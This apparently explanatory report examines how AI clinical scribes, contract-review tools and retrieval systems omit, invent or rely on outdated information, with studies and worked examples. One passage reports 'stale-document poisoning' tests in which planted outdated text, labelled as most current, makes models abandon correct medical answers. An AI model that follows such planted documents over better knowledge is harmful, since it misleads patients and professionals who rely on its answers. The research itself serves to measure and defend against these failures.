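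Comparing products under a single standard is safer, but the results still depend on which standard is used. Under the sceptical instruction, the share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the sign-off instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. But the sign-off review upheld all 134 errors that the panel had upheld in this sample, so individual findings such as the splint and the false allergy don't depend on the choice of instruction.

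The standard also affects which errors seem most common. The sceptical panel upheld 32.2% of candidate errors involving a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those involving fabricated content, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel was told to resolve doubts in the note's favour. In 10 of 40 rejections that the researchers examined, the panel rejected an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A companion study found that language models also have trouble detecting omissions in notes.

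As a result, omissions make up only 23.1% of the census findings. In three earlier audits of AI-written notes, human reviewers put the share between 54% and 86%. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class in the census too. The 23.1% figure therefore does not show that newer scribes leave out less.

### What other reviewers counted

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from doctors who had used an AI scribe with their own patients. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered for a two-month pilot in 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes, and the doctors rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained details mentioned during the visit that the scribe misattributed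 or included by accident, such as a spouse's anxiety medication recorded as the patient's.

The doctors counted an omission when the draft lacked something they would have written themselves. This standard is sensible for a working note, but it relies on memory. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, so they would have missed any detail that they had forgotten and the scribe had also left out. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the pilot had requested. The census found omissions in 15.4% of its notes, close to the pilot's 18%, but the two studies used such different methods that the agreement may be coincidence.

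Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the 356 notes were free from significant errors. The other 19 each contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, and only 68% of all the notes received a perfect score. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and a third left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. University staff ran the pilot. According to figures from the scribe's vendor, the doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of the notes unchanged. Some of the unchanged notes may have needed no correction.

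*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller percentages, but it counts sentences instead of notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly changing the instructions given to GPT-4, and paid doctors to compare the resulting notes with the transcripts. The doctors found unsupported content in 1.47% of note sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of transcript sentences.

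These rates are much lower than 31.3%, but they are per sentence. A note in this study averaged about 29 sentences, and its transcript about 110. The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omissions in 450 notes, or roughly two hallucinations for every five notes and nearly four omissions per note.

The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. A single hallucination is therefore more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as Asgari and colleagues infer, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

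GPT-4 worked from written transcripts, so these errors arose in the writing step, and the experiments show that their number depends heavily on how the model is instructed. One revision of the instructions added detailed rules on style and told the model to mark missing information as unknown. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In another plausible change, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions from 24 to 47. A vendor could make a change like this without the doctor noticing any difference in how the notes read. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current scribes.

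In Ontario, a public agency tested scribes before doctors could buy them through the province. Supply Ontario, which handles government purchasing, gave each bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that came back. The provincial auditor later reviewed their comments on the 20 products that won approval. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), every one of the 20 had made at least one kind of error:

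- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine fabricated content. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy to the treatment plan, and others recorded findings such as "no masses found" that nobody had discussed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six had this problem in both.

Two recordings are too few to establish an error rate for any product, but they do show that the problem wasn't confined to a few weak vendors. The test may even have been too easy, because the vendors produced their notes unobserved. They attested that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have processed a recording several times.

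The errors had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a product could have scored zero on it and still passed.

The health consultant Will Falk objects that the audit tested scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). His first point is fair, and scribes have probably improved since then, but the products in the census made the same kinds of mistakes in the summer of 2026, including wrong drugs and invented findings. On his second point, Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the province didn't require them to confirm in the software that they had done so.

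### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Doctors also forget things, mishear patients and copy down the wrong dose. The census has no comparison with notes written by people and checked the same way, so it can't show whether AI scribes leave patients worse off.

The largest comparison comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what wrote them. Reddy's university, the University of Washington, reported in *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) that the clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits.

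The gap between the clinicians and the scribes varied widely by visit. For a visit about back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes averaged 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). For a heart failure visit, the scores were 38.4 and 32.8 (epocrates). Across all the visits, the scribes were furthest behind on thoroughness. The gap was wider when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks (The Hospitalist), which suggests that speech recognition caused part of the problem. The researchers disclosed no ties to scribe companies.

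The conditions may have favoured the clinicians, who could work on their notes without patients waiting. Another weakness is that the scale asks raters for an overall impression of qualities such as organization and usefulness. In an earlier study of emergency department notes, which Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale had almost no correlation. Six people rated each note in the veterans study, which should even out some of the disagreement. Noisy ratings are also unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points, though the smaller gaps should be treated with more caution.

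*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a scribe made by Suki AI, and all its authors had ties to the company. Raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. The raters' standard may be rather broad, since they found hallucinations in a fifth of physicians' notes, but they applied it to both groups, and the result was unfavorable to the company's product.

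Asgari and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, arguing that their best set-ups did better than clinicians, whose notes have about one error and four omissions each by an earlier estimate. One of those set-ups left 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note. The difference between 3.4 and 4 means very little because different reviewers produced the two figures under different standards. In a more useful comparison, clinicians on the company's team wrote notes from the transcripts, and the researchers assessed them the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

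The evidence is mixed on whether AI scribes invent more than people do. The evidence on completeness is more consistent. Clinicians left out less in the Tortus AI experiment and scored higher for thoroughness in the veterans study. Both findings concern drafts that no doctor has corrected. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, led an earlier audit of five AI scribes. She told the journal Federal Practitioner, in an article that The Hospitalist carried, that there was no research on the edited notes that go into patients' charts.

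## Why does AI contract review miss clauses with unusual wording?

Contract-review tools can tell the user that a clause doesn't exist when it does, which goes further than an AI scribe leaving a diagnosis out of a note. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, Vals AI's February 2025 comparison of four legal AI products with a group of lawyers, includes an example. The test supplied a services agreement between the software firm GlobalLogic and a client, and asked for any text relating to "most favored nation" clauses.

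A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause requires a seller to give a customer terms at least as good as any other customer's, including any better terms it offers others later. The name comes from trade treaties, so a contract between two companies can easily include such a promise without using the name, as GlobalLogic's agreement does. In one sentence of section 3.9.2, under the heading "Assignment of GlobalLogic Personnel", GlobalLogic promises the client access to staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer".

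The lawyers and CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, found the sentence. Harvey Assistant returned an irrelevant passage, and Vincent AI and Oliver found no relevant clause. Yet all four products answered correctly when another question asked for an agreement's "assignment clause", because they only had to copy out the section called "Assignment".

Anyone buying a company needs to know about these promises, because the company's contracts usually come with it. Noah Waisberg, in *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, gives the example of a large buyer such as IBM or Accenture finding itself bound by an old MFN clause. A buyer can offer less or drop the deal if it learns of the clause in time, but if its tool reports no MFN clause, it has no reason to look for one in a section about staffing.

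Waisberg, a former mergers lawyer, runs Zuva, which sells a competing contract-review tool. He calls the clause "pretty standard", which makes the miss look worse for his competitors, and reports that Zuva's software found it every time. His experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o is more informative. He pasted a shortened version of the contract into the chat, and the reply was that it contained no MFN language. The reply also described MFN clauses as often promising terms "no less favorable than those offered to others", nearly the wording the model had missed. Later that day, the same prompts produced an answer that quoted the clause and called it the closest thing to an MFN in the agreement, but still concluded there was no explicit MFN clause.

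Part of the difficulty may be recognizing this as an MFN clause, since most descriptions of MFN clauses concern prices and this one concerns access to staff. The example is also only one question about one contract, which Vals AI picked at random to illustrate a common type of error. Over all 30 extraction questions, CoCounsel scored 73.2% and Harvey Assistant 75.1%, slightly above the lawyers' 71.1%.

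### How a search step can hide the clause

Vals AI tested finished products from the outside, so its results can't show where each one went wrong. The language model may never have received the clause, because a retrieval system passes on only the $k$ chunks that score as most similar to the question.

Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding has just two numbers. One measures how far a passage is about a customer's terms compared with other customers' terms, and the other how far it is about staffing. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a plain meaning.) The question about MFN clauses is entirely about comparison, so $q = (1, 0)$. Section 3.9.2 has five sentences, and four of them cover assigning, approving and replacing staff, so its chunk might be $c = (1, 4)$. The similarity is

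$$\cos(q,c) = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 4}{\sqrt{1^2+0^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+4^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.24$$

A section on comparing GlobalLogic's fees with market rates might be $(4, 1)$. It scores $4/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.97$, although it contains no MFN promise. With 200 chunks and $k = 10$, the ranking could look like this:

| Rank | Chunk | Similarity | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
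| 1 | Comparing fees with market rates | 0.97 | Yes |
| 2 | Annual price review | 0.91 | Yes |
| 10 | Volume discounts | 0.45 | Yes |
| 11 | Late payment | 0.43 | No |
| 38 | Section 3.9.2, including the MFN sentence | 0.24 | No |

The model finds no MFN clause in the ten passages it reads and reports that there is none. That is true of the ten passages, but the lawyer takes it as a statement about the whole contract. If the system had stored the MFN sentence as its own chunk, with an embedding of perhaps $(1, 1)$, the sentence would have scored 0.71 and ranked in the top ten. But smaller chunks lose their context more often, as the typhoon passage did.

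Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how much harder search becomes when the question and the answer are only indirectly connected. They used questions from *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and avoids repeating that sentence's words in the question. For example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character can't eat brandade. Connecting the two requires knowing that brandade contains fish.

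The researchers ranked every line by its similarity to the question and measured how much of the ranked list a system had to retrieve to be sure of including the relevant sentence. It had to retrieve about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and more than 202,000, about a fifth of the whole, from a text of a million. Search stayed fairly efficient when the question asked about fish directly.

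The cut-off is more damaging in contract review because questions often have several answers. When Vals AI asked for any text related to disclaimers of warranties, the expected answer was three separate clauses. Every product found at least one, but none found all three. A partial list is harder to recognize as a failure than an empty one, because everything on it is correct.

The same pattern appeared when Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for answers that needed two to four facts. The top ten chunks included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. With those ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of a sample of 50 questions correctly. It got 86% right when the researchers gave it every article that contained a needed fact, along with 20 irrelevant ones. The comparison favours the second set-up, which guarantees that the evidence is present,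 but it shows that GPT-5 could answer many more of the questions once it had the text.

In their test on scientific papers, models also wrongly reported that information was missing, as in the MFN case. Each question identified a paper by its first author's name or a few words of its title, details that a chunk from the middle of the paper lacks. Five leading models declined to answer 24% to 40% of the 38 answerable questions when given retrieved chunks, and 13% to 18% when given the full papers. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions.

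### A mathematical limit on search

Better embedding models should be better at matching a clause to its legal name. However, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a model cannot return every possible combination of passages if the lists of numbers it uses to represent text are too short.

Suppose a collection has $n$ passages, and for any $k$ of them there should be some question that ranks exactly those $k$ on top. Suppose also that the chosen passages must beat all the others by a score gap of at least $2\gamma$, so that small disturbances don't change the result. Then the number of entries in each embedding, $d$, must satisfy

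$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ passages. The proof relies on the fact that each set needs its own question. Two questions that pick out different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart on the map of meanings, and a map with $d$ dimensions has room for only so many points at that spacing.

For a contract of 1,000 chunks, sets of 10 and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 23 dimensions. Ordinary embeddings have far more than that, so this limit doesn't explain why a tool would miss one clause in one agreement. For sets of 1,000 passages from a million, the minimum is 3,296 dimensions, while large search systems typically use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. A buyer searching a very large archive for every contract with a certain combination of terms could therefore reach this limit.

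In practice, embeddings can need many more dimensions than the theoretical minimum. When the researchers adjusted the numbers directly to fit the test, with no language involved, they still needed more than 18 dimensions for pairs from 100 documents, although the formula gives 4. They also built a test from sentences as simple as "Jon likes apples", with questions such as who likes apples, and even the best embedding models did badly on it. The questions and sentences in that test use matching words, so the difficulty comes from the number of different combinations a system has to be able to return. This problem is separate from unusual wording and can add to it.

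### When the whole contract is in view

Many current models can take in an entire contract at once, which removes the search step. They can still miss a clause, as GPT-4o apparently did with the text Waisberg pasted into the chat.

In a language model, attention controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Attention can easily link the question to the contract when the same word appears in both. *NoLiMa* removes that overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House in the hidden sentence, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. A model has to connect the two using its own knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden.

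Models were good at finding relevant information in short texts even when it shared no words with the question, but they did much worse in long texts. At 32,000 tokens, which is probably shorter than GlobalLogic's 79-page agreement, 11 models scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, which is less effective at finding relevant information in a long text when no words match.

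Some newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with texts of up to a million characters, and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one version, a second sentence elsewhere in the text supplied the connecting fact. Gemini 3 Flash correctly cited the sentence about the character 99.5% of the time. The rate was 95.1% for GPT-5, 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but a buyer of legal software may not know which one it uses.

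Finding an MFN clause in a contract may also be harder than these tests. The tests hide a sentence in pages of unrelated fiction, but a contract has dozens of other clauses about prices, services and customers, several of which look more like an MFN clause than the real one does.

### How often do models report that a clause isn't there?

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 102 of the 510 commercial contracts in the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), which come from public company filings. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, had marked the passages that belong to each of 41 clause types. For each contract, 19 models received the full text with questions about the clause types, and instructions to reply "no related clause" if they found nothing. About 30% of the 4,128 questions had an answer in the contract.

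The table gives the share of those answerable questions on which a model wrongly replied "no related clause". The last column gives the share on which it returned the whole marked passage. The paper doesn't list that second share, but it can be calculated from the paper's F1 and F2 scores, two accuracy measures that weight the same two quantities differently.

| Model, mid-2025 | Wrongly replied "no related clause" | Returned the whole passage (calculated) |
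|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 1.1% | about 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | about 69% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | about 70% |
| Qwen3 8B, compressed (open) | 30.6% | about 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B (open) | 0.0% | about 31% |

The four proprietary models rarely reported a clause as absent, but they failed to return the full passage for roughly three in ten clauses. Leaving out even a few words counted as a failure. Some of these omissions would not matter to a lawyer, but others would, for example if the missing words contained an exception. A user who sees part of a clause also has less reason to keep looking than a user who sees none of it.

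The rate of false "no related clause" replies can mislead, since a model can score perfectly without finding the right clauses. Gemma 3 4B never gave that reply wrongly because it nearly always returned some text, even for contracts without the clause.

Results also varied by clause type. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 out of 1 on the contract's governing law and the names of the parties, which tend to use standard wording. GPT-4.1 mini and the open model Gemma 3 12B both scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. These clauses are rarer and can be expensive to miss, so an average over all 41 types overstates how well a tool handles the clauses a buyer may care about most.

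The models in *ContractEval* are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But the paper's questions were easier than the one in the Vals test. For "most favored nation" clauses, *ContractEval* asked whether the buyer is entitled to better terms if a third party gets them, which already translates the legal label into plain language.

A developer can reduce misses by setting a tool to return anything that might be relevant, but this can create much more reading. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) tested an older and much smaller model that marks passages instead of writing answers. The model was set to find 90% of the relevant passages where possible. On the 102 test contracts, it found 82.2% of the relevant passages but returned 30,464 candidates, about 14 for every relevant passage found. It also returned something for 45.4% of the questions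 that had no answer. A lawyer who has to dismiss that many false alarms may well start skimming.

The same study's measurements include a small silent failure. Tekin chose the model's cut-offs using 62 other contracts, none of which had a clause about source code escrow (depositing a program's code with a third party for safekeeping). The system therefore had no cut-off for that clause type and returned nothing for it. One test contract had such a clause, in five passages, and the system missed all five while scoring a false-alarm rate of 0% for that type.

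It is harder still to notice that a clause has been removed. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in real contracts to produce more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws included vague wording, contradictions, misused terms, broken cross-references and missing text. Some conflicted with another part of the contract and others with the law. The researchers cite a construction dispute in which a missing waiver of consequential damages led to $14.5 million in liability, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

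Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether contracts contained a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed CUAD contracts, but only about half of its warnings were right, and its overall accuracy was close to chance. GPT-4o mini caught only about half of the flawed contracts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' explanations of the flaws at around 4 out of 5 for clarity but around 2 out of 5 for completeness, so a lawyer reading them would have found them clear and had little sign of how much they left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash was partly grading its own work, and the flaws may differ from the mistakes real drafters make because Gemini 2.0 Flash, another of the four models, wrote them.

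### When the definition is somewhere else

A tool can also find the right clause but misread it because the contract defines an ordinary word in an unusual way on another page. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give an example from a distribution agreement in CUAD. One clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the agreement defines elsewhere as the names listed in Exhibit A. The clause therefore doesn't cover a confusingly similar name that belongs to someone else and isn't on the list, though the ordinary meaning of the word suggests that it does. A model asked whether the distributor must report such a name answered wrongly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

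A retrieval system often doesn't give the model the definition. In tests on CUAD contracts, several search methods each returned eight passages per question, and those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The reporting clause doesn't indicate that the word has a special meaning, so nothing prompts the model to look for one.

Asking a model the same question again may not correct a wrong answer. Wu and Xiao tested this with made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, so that they could control which words had unusual meanings. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 multiple-choice questions wrong. They then asked each question ten more times, with the randomness setting high enough for the answers to vary. On 93 of the 229, or 41%, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. Taking a majority vote left 62% of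 the errors uncorrected.

On these questions, the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer because the word's familiar meaning makes that answer very likely. For common words with a new meaning, the model's stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. GPT-6 Astra made fewer mistakes, but it still got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

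The researchers didn't run the ten-fold repetition on contracts, so the 41% may not apply there. On CUAD, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about how a clause applies to a particular case, and it got 320 wrong without the contract's definition. Supplying the definition corrected 163 of those but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions depend on other documents, including an exhibit that had been blacked out of the public filing.

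The error rate without definitions was 13.2%, weighted to represent all 6,529 questions in the collection. That figure is approximate because language models wrote the questions and the expected answers. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the expected answer on only 13.

Missing definitions also don't seem to explain why tools miss clauses, because adding definitions in a separate test changed the score for locating clauses by at most 0.3 percentage points. Definitions matter when someone asks what a clause means for a specific situation.

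### How small miss rates add up

A tool that misses 5% of relevant clauses may sound reliable, but a buyer needs all of them. Suppose a set of contracts contains 20 clauses that matter, and the tool misses each with probability $m$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is $(1-m)^{20}$, so the chance of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1-m)^{20}$$

With $m = 0.05$, the buyer's chance of receiving an incomplete list is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. The table shows the same calculation for some of *ContractEval*'s rates of false "no related clause" replies.

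| Chance of missing each clause | Chance of at least one miss in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview) | 20% |
| 2.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 40% |
| 5% (illustration) | 64% |
| 7.1% (GPT-4.1) | 77% |
| 30.6% (Qwen3 8B, compressed) | 99.9% |

The chance of missing at least one clause grows with the size of the review. Waisberg notes that checking a company before buying it often involves hundreds of documents, and with 100 relevant clauses, even a 1.1% miss rate gives a 67% chance of at least one miss.

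Real misses are probably not independent. A company may use the same oddly worded clause in every customer contract, and a tool that misses it once is likely to miss it everywhere. In the extreme case, the tool either finds all 20 clauses or misses all 20, so the chance of missing any is only 5%. The average number of missed clauses is still $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, the same as when misses are independent, but the misses are concentrated in a few reviews instead of spread over many.

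### Lawyers miss things too

The same calculation applies to people, and the lawyers in the Vals test missed a lot. The hardest extraction question asked for 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right and the lawyers got 39.2%, about the same as Vincent AI and Harvey Assistant. Asked whether a contract could be terminated for breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but didn't mention that the party at fault sometimes has time to fix the problem first. All four AI tools mentioned it.

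Vals AI attributes many of the lawyers' lost points to short answers. Some lawyers may have known the missing details and thought them unnecessary, but a client who received the short answer would still have lacked them. The lawyers also didn't know they were taking part in a test, so their work was probably closer to everyday practice than that of the vendors, who, according to Waisberg, ran their own products.

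AI tools may also be more likely than lawyers to volunteer a warning. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported on a 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai that compared 13 AI tools with in-house lawyers on 30 contract-drafting tasks. In the tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools included an explicit warning in 83% of their drafts, general-purpose tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none. In one task, the AI tools pointed out that New York courts might refuse to enforce a penalty clause, but the lawyers didn't.

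A lawyer asked to draft a clause may not think the job includes a risk assessment, so the zero doesn't prove that the lawyers overlooked the risks. The tasks also involved writing new text from instructions that already contained the risky term. A tool that is good at warning about such a term can still miss a similar one on page 40 of a contract, under a heading about staff.

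## How does outdated data get into a confident analysis?

A contract tool can find every clause and still mislead its user if the parties amended the contract last week and the tool has the old copy. The same thing happens with prices, medical advice, software settings and court rulings. Outdated text is harder to spot than invented text because it comes from a real source and was once right.

### A price change on Monday

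Suppose a manufacturer has a RAG system that refreshes its search index every Friday. On Monday a supplier raises the price of a part from €40 to €46. On Wednesday a manager asks the system whether next quarter's parts fit the budget.

| Day | Supplier's price | Price in the search index |
|---|---|---|
| Friday: the index refreshes | €40 | €40 |
| Monday: the supplier raises the price | €46 | €40 |
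| Wednesday: the system writes the analysis | €46 | €40 |
| Friday: the index refreshes again | €46 | €46 |

The analysis makes four statements:

1. The supplier charges €40 per part.
2. The production plan calls for 10,000 parts.
3. The parts will cost €400,000.
4. That is €20,000 below the budget of €420,000.

The retrieved documents support the price, the quantity and the budget, and the rest is correct arithmetic, so a groundedness check would give the analysis 4 out of 4. But three of the four statements are false because one number is out of date. The parts will actually cost €460,000, which is €40,000 over budget.

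After Friday's refresh, the same question gets the right answer. The manager still has Wednesday's incorrect analysis, and nobody can find out why it was wrong unless the system logged the passages it retrieved.

If prices are equally likely to change on any day, a weekly refresh leaves each new price out of the index for 3.5 days on average. For a price that changes once a month, the index would be wrong about 12% of the time.

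### Five routes for old information

| Where the old information is | What the user sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | A fluent answer, often without a source | The facts changed after training ended |
| A search index that is due for a refresh | A citation to the right document | The document has changed since the system copied it |
| A superseded version in the collection | A citation to a real, relevant document | A newer version exists but ranked lower |
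| A cached or batch-updated table behind a tool | A successful query, run today | The date when the table last received new data |
| An agent's own stored notes | A specific value, such as a port number | A later note gives a different value |

When models answer without any documents, their training cut-off can make them less accurate on recent changes. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 "knowledge reversals" in medicine, law, software and platform policy, in which official sources had replaced an earlier answer. They asked 12 models about 87 recent medical reversals and 33 that were long settled. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 both got all the settled ones right, but only 76% and 87% of the recent ones, respectively. The recent questions may also have been harder, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

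An outdated page can outrank its replacement because retrieval systems rank by relevance, and the older page may discuss the topic at greater length. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one passage that had the current answer and 50 that didn't. Of the passages the rerankers wrongly placed above the current one, 84% to 98% were obsolete. That share depends partly on how many of the 50 were old, but the rerankers made these errors even though they had the date of every passage.

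The newest version isn't always the right one. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked a standard retrieval system for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Version 2.0 has no such setting. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the pages for later versions describe the setting and so match the question better.

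Tools add their own delay. For example, a company might copy its sales figures into a reporting table at the start of each month. An agent that queries the table on the 28th gets a well-formed result timestamped that day, even though the newest sale in the table is four weeks old.

An agent can retrieve outdated information when it stores a new fact without removing the old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. Both notes match a question about the port almost equally well. In Yadav's tests, average similarity to the original note was 0.81 for contradictory notes and 0.80 for restatements of the same fact, so no similarity threshold could separate them. The model gave the old value for 15% to 40% of questions when it had to answer, depending on the type of fact, and for 5% to 30% when it could abstain.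 The tests used a small model and templated facts, and Yadav sells a memory product that addresses this problem.

### What models do when old and new text conflict

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single outdated passage harms a model's answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, then generated 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most recent information.

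In the comparison below, every model received three passages, one of which had the current answer. Either the other two were both irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and the other was outdated. Responses that were neither right nor wrong were abstentions.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
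| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the effect differed by model. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 7B was right 42% of the time when the current one came first and 70% when it came last. A developer who tunes the order for one model could therefore get more wrong answers after switching to another.

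Recognizing that text is outdated doesn't always stop a model from using it. Llama 70B answered 36% of questions incorrectly when it identified the old passage as outdated but failed to identify the current one as current, compared with 4% when it judged both correctly.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones handle at least some conflicts better. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an old page carries a recent download date. This can happen if a system saved the current page yesterday and fetches an outdated mirror of the website today. In one example, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. An older Wikipedia revision lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a newer one lists the Boston Bruins.

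The models saw both revisions with their true dates, plus a made-up "collection date" for each. One collection date matched the date in the question, and the other was the following day. With nothing else changed, five open models gave the current answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often when the matching date was on the older revision instead of the newer one. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt told the models not to choose by collection date.

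GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were barely affected, with changes of at most 2.3 points on Wikipedia pages. The large losses in the open models appeared only when the collection dates were close to the date in the question, but this is probably common in practice, since people often ask about today and systems fetch pages the same day.

A document can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then added one short outdated recommendation. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. Llama 70B switched on 58 of 64 medical questions, but on only 7 of 42 software questions.

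Part of this effect comes from the instructions. In the main test, the prompt labeled the old text the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, outdated text overturned 30% of Llama 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 7B's. Adding only the instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Developers often tell a model to rely on retrieved documents because this reduces invented answers, but the same instruction makes an outdated document more harmful.

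Having models favor their training over the documents would not help either. When the researchers supplied an up-to-date recommendation instead, models corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong on their own. A model should follow a document only when it is newer than the model's knowledge, so it needs a way to tell which is newer.

### Retracted papers and overruled judgments

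Journals retract (withdraw) papers, usually because of serious errors or misconduct, but copies remain in circulation, many without a retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, and found about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

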